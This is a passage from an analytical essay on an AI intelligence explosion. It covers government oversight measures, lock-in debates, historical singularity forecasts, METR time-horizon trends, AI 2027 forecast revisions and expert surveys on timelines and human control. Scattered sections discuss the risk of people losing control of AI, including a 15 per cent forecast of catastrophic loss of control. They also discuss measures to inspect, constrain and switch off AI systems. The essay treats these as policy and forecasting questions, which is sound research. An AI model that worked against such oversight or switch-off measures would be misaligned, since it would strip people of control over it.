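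Their first priority is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI systems do, how fast algorithms are improving and how companies supervise the systems they use internally. Independent evaluators could test a system before a company uses it for the company's own research, or work inside the company permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

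The second is to be able to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider:

- allowing development to continue only if companies meet safety requirements or accept limits on how much capabilities can rise in a given period;
- developing ways to verify that companies and countries are keeping to any agreement to slow down;
- working with data centres on options to pause particular AI research workloads;
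- requiring companies to run some tests and systems on networks with no outside connection.

Governments could also fund safety research, share information about incidents with rivals and run war games. These powers would be dangerous if misused, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow down every company except one it favours. Delaying AI development would also postpone medical and other benefits.

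The third priority is to help society adapt. Governments would write emergency plans, build defences against AI-designed diseases and make sure official AI systems obey the law. Citizens would get access to AI good enough to detect and challenge abuses by the state.

The warning that time to act is running out is only as strong as the case for a rapid intelligence explosion, which depends on how much progress additional research effort would produce, and that is uncertain. But a government that prepares early wastes only some money and staff time if progress is slow, while one that waits may have no time to write the rules if progress is fast. This is a good argument for reporting requirements but a much weaker one for a long pause, which would be expensive in either case.

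### Will the effects wash out?

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he considers lock-in one of the weakest points in his case. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supported it. He had relied on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, which filled some of the gap.

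The case for lock-in depends heavily on how likely later events are to overturn an early choice. If an arrangement has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each century, it has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 years and less than a one-in-30,000 chance of surviving for 10,000. If AI cut the risk to 0.01 per cent a century, the arrangement would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. There is plenty of historical evidence about arrangements with the higher risk, but none about arrangements with the lower risk.

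Rapid progress could also make the effects of early choices fade sooner. If a century's worth of new technology arrived every decade, an arrangement might face ten times as many shocks in the same number of years. With the same 10 per cent risk for each century's worth of change, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of collapsing within 100 calendar years. Early choices would be least secure before any institution was strong enough to lock them in.

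People also have a poor record of judging which moments are decisive. Many early Christians expected the world to end within their lifetimes. French revolutionaries thought they had started history afresh and restarted the calendar at Year I, but Napoleon abolished their calendar about 12 years later. The feeling of living at a turning point is therefore weak evidence of being at one. This poor record doesn't count directly against a specific mechanism that earlier generations didn't have, such as digital error correction.

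The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill questioned this in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), years before he and Moorhouse wrote about the intelligence explosion. He argued that if humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, then without other evidence the chance that this century is the most influential is one in 10,000, and it would take very strong evidence to overcome those odds. He also argued that knowledge has been growing, so later generations may be able to use their influence better. Someone in 1600 who wanted to improve the distant future might have spent everything on spreading the wrong religion, and people today may be making mistakes just as large.

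Toby Ord replied that the starting odds should favour early centuries, because an event such as extinction or permanent lock-in can happen only once and leaves later generations with less to decide. If each century has a one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing such an event, it is about 22,000 times as likely to happen in the tenth century as in the ten-thousandth. The answer therefore depends heavily on which starting assumption seems reasonable, and also on the evidence about AI.

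The decision claim doesn't require this century to be the most influential of all, and neither does MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. A choice could deserve great care even if a hundred later ones mattered more. But MacAskill's point about ignorance affects which choices people should try to make permanent. A government that wrote detailed values into machines meant to last a million years would also preserve its mistakes. A government that made sure its successors could inspect the machines, change their goals and switch them off would need to predict much less about the world after the singularity.

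## When is it forecast, and what do the forecasts assume?

How long people have to make such choices depends on when machines surpass them. Writers have been predicting dates for more than a century. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded in 1909 that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil predicted that machines would match human intelligence in 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045.

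Adams and Good were wrong. Vinge was right that the singularity would not happen before 2005. He also expected it to happen by 2030, which is about four years away.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Shane Legg with the method of estimating how much computing power it would take to match the human brain, then working out when computers would provide it. To the objection that every technology eventually stops improving, Kurzweil replied that when one does, a faster-improving one takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Fisher and Severini point out that he extends this pattern back to the Big Bang. That makes it a theory of history, so expertise in computer chips is of little help in judging it.

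### Curves fitted to long-run growth

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, Li and colleagues noted that the population was still finite. The date was von Foerster's 115th birthday, so he may not have been entirely serious about the exact day.

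The curve was a hyperbola. Population in any year was about 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the number of years left until the final date. Each doubling therefore took about half the time remaining. With 67 years left in 1960, the next three doublings would take about 33, 17 and 8 years. The table compares the curve with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|
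| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than 30 years the curve, if anything, underestimated world population. But the population's growth rate peaked in the late 1960s, whereas the curve implied that it would keep rising. Someone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was accurate for about 25 years after it had started to fail.

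The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993 for both the long acceleration and its end. More people have more ideas, and better ideas about farming let the land feed more people. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something and inventions spread to everybody, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the population grows hyperbolically. This growth equation has the same form as the model of automated AI research, with λ − β equal to 1. The acceleration ended because richer parents chose to have fewer children, so better technology no longer produced more inventors at the same rate.

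AI research doesn't have that weak link, because a company that halves the cost of running its AI systems has good reason to run more of them. But other links could break if the company runs out of chips, electricity or investors, or if a government stops it. A good fit to past data is weak evidence that none of this will happen, so a forecaster also needs a reason to expect each link to hold.

In 2000, Robin Hanson divided economic history into periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers and every 909 years among farmers, with the doubling time approaching 6.3 years under industry. If the next transition multiplied the growth rate by as much as either of the previous two did, the economy would double every one to two weeks. This estimate of future growth is precise, but it rests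 on only two transitions, and the method is much less informative about when a third would occur.

In 2020 David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to a growth model and fitted it to 12,000 years of economic output. The median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman didn't believe that output would become infinite, and took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it looks. The model also predicted faster growth than the world has had in recent decades, and von Foerster's curve first went wrong by predicting too much growth too.

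### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The most influential current forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. When METR (2026) revised its tests in January, it estimated that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

The forecast date depends heavily on the choice of trend. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes. The next table shows when models would reach a month of work (167 hours) and three months (500 hours) if each trend continued from there.

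| Trend | Doubling time | One month of work | Three months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | June 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 | March 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | June 2027 |

Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend, in which the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every three months. They suggest that by mid-2028 AI systems will complete AI research projects that last several months. If the trend continued from Opus 4.5, AI systems would reach three-month tasks a year earlier, so the mid-2028 date allows for some slowdown.

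The newest models are hard to place on any of these trends. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, describes Claude Mythos Preview's later result of roughly 16 hours as the upper edge of the range METR could measure. In March, METR (2026) reported that its test had no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. A forecast about projects lasting months therefore extends the trend far beyond the tasks METR has tested.

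One of the measure's main authors listed other limits in a note published by METR (2026). The tasks are mostly in software and research, and time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen and clicking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee is about two minutes. Some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more, which the test has too few tasks to measure. Most projects that last months involve other people, but none of METR's tasks do. It is therefore unclear whether a system with a time horizon of three years would need a manager's feedback as often as a person would, or would need none.

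Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace most knowledge workers. He objects that the tasks have to suit automatic scoring, that mistakes carry a penalty in few of them, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. These are good objections to any particular figure, but they weaken the trend less, because if the test makes every model look ten times as capable as it is, the doubling time stays the same.

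The trend is less reliable if the exaggeration is growing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam compared METR's benchmark with figures on real work inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The gap is partly because METR timed generally skilled people, while company staff know their own code and work faster.

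If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay the forecasts by only about five doublings, or 15 months at the fastest rate. But Naam found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If task length was 16 minutes in October 2026, it would reach a month of work in early 2029 if it doubled every three months, or in late 2033 if it doubled every nine. Four months of data from one company are too little to show which rate is closer, and researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

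### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, tells a month-by-month story instead of extrapolating one measure. In the story, an AI company automates its programming early in 2027, then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines the programming step as a system that does the work of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The forecasters said they had to rely partly on intuition because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate from.

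According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was the single most likely year for Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, though many readers took it as the date the authors expected. His median was already 2028, the other authors' medians were later, and the post suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. It also said that if developers aligned the superintelligence, power would by default go to a few dozen technology executives and American officials. In that case, a very small group of people would still make the important decisions after the singularity.

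Since then the authors have changed their dates several times. According to 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the version of their model released in December 2025 gave May 2031 for an "automated coder" and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is a system so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's own median for it was then late 2029, but in April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change partly to METR's new trend, which was faster. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Opus 4.6, and had lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

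The predictions in *AI 2027* have been fairly good so far. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, and later data raised this to about 75 per cent. This supports the general pace it predicted, but covers only the period before the story's dramatic part begins.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a simple version with three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over their normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If AI made programmers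 only 1.2 times as fast at the start, the date would be May 2029. If instead the gain took ten months to double, the date would be early 2030.

Their full forecasts were very uncertain. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland put a 10 per cent chance on a date before June 2027 and another 10 per cent on a date after October 2070.

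Less than three months later the authors changed their minds again, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. That is 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

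In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, roughly defined as the point when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028, while their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

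The agreement between these methods is weak evidence because several rely on Anthropic's own measurements or its employees' estimates of their productivity. METR's figure is also uncertain, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index behind that estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

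Forecasters should respond to evidence, even if that means revising often. But if one report can move a forecast this far, the next report might move it just as much.

### Surveys and individual forecasts

Large surveys give much later dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a poll in April and May that asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) said 2047. The milestone is demanding because AI lagging behind such professionals in a single occupation would delay it.

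Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was when machines could fully automate all occupations, the date was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022.

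The same survey asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which says that once AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. A majority gave the argument at least about an even chance of being broadly right. The question didn't ask when AI would be doing the research, so the answers don't provide a date. But they show that the idea had considerable support among researchers even when most of them thought human-level machines were decades away.

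Both surveys predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which changed at least one prominent forecaster's mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. The evidence from mathematics is strong, but it comes from a field where computers can check the answers.

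The researcher Ege Erdil was less convinced. In a debate Patel published two weeks later as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Patel and Erdil are both well informed and had seen the same results, so more knowledge of current AI probably wouldn't bring their dates closer.

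### Dates for different events

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each forecaster is predicting.

| Kind of event | What would happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI does the work of the best AI researchers | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues); within a couple of years (Patel) |
| Ability | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert); 2047 (median superforecaster) |
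| Ability | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50 per cent by 2047 (AI researchers) |
| Automation | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50 per cent by 2116 (AI researchers) |
| Automation | Full automation | 2040 (Erdil's median) |
| Acceleration | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | 20 per cent before 2029 (Erdil) |
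| Merger | Human and machine intelligence combine | 2045 (Kurzweil) |
| Loss of control | People catastrophically lose control of AI | 15 per cent by September 2029 (Christiano) |

Someone could consistently expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and full automation in 2040, if robots and regulations take time. But forecasters disagree about the pace of progress as well as definitions. Most of those who expect automated research in 2027 think it will soon produce AI that can do everything else. Someone who accepts that date but doesn't expect expert-level AI until 2050 has to explain what would hold up progress for more than 20 years.

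Only the last forecast in the table is about who is in control. Even the definitions of the automated coder and the superhuman researcher refer to what a company would rather do, which assumes that people still run the company. To predict a handover of control from any of the other dates, a forecaster would have to estimate how long people would keep control after machines surpassed them, which could be anywhere from no time to forever.

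### Who will be in control in 2035?

Pew Research Center and Elon University canvassed experts on whether, by 2035, smart machines would be designed to let humans easily control most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of the 540 people who took part, 56 per cent said no and 44 per cent said yes.

The figures describe the people who responded, not experts in general. Pew and Elon invited more than 10,000 people, encouraged them to pass on the invitation, and described the result as a nonscientific, nonrandom, opt-in sample. Most of the people they invited didn't respond, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. The canvass ran from June to August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT.

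The question is also much narrower than the decision claim. It concerns how companies design their products and whether individuals can easily control decisions in their own lives. Someone could answer no because social media companies hide their settings, and still expect people to make every important political decision in 2035. The 44 per cent included people who hoped for easy human control as well as people who expected it.

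In the written answers in Elon University's *Credited Responses* (2023), a common reason for answering no was that powerful companies and governments have little incentive to give individuals more control. The digital theorist Douglas Rushkoff expected people not to control automated technology because they don't control today's technology. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future thought people would most often believe, wrongly, that they were in control, because they could choose freely among the options the system offered. He thought this would do little harm as long as they could easily choose something that wasn't on the list.

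### Assumptions that move the dates

A few assumptions account for most of the differences between current forecasts:

- **Whether doubling times keep shrinking.** The METR note reports that one parameter in the AI Futures model, which sets how quickly successive doublings get easier or harder, can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Forecasters have little data with which to choose its value.
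- **Whether automated research speeds itself up.** Estimates of the returns to research effort are too imprecise to settle this, and chance breakthroughs could shift the date too.
- **Whether test results carry over to ordinary work.** If real-world ability is merely some years behind the benchmarks, the dates shift by that much. If it is also improving more slowly, they shift by far more.
- **Whether money and chips keep growing.** In late 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is close to the output of the whole world economy today, so either AI transforms the economy by then or the trend breaks. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow.
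- **Whether anyone deliberately slows down.** The AI Futures dates assume that developers go as fast as they technically can.

The last assumption was already in doubt in late 2026. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast partly to argue for a pause or a much slower pace. If they succeed, a superhuman AI researcher probably won't arrive in 2027, and the missed date won't show whether their model was right.
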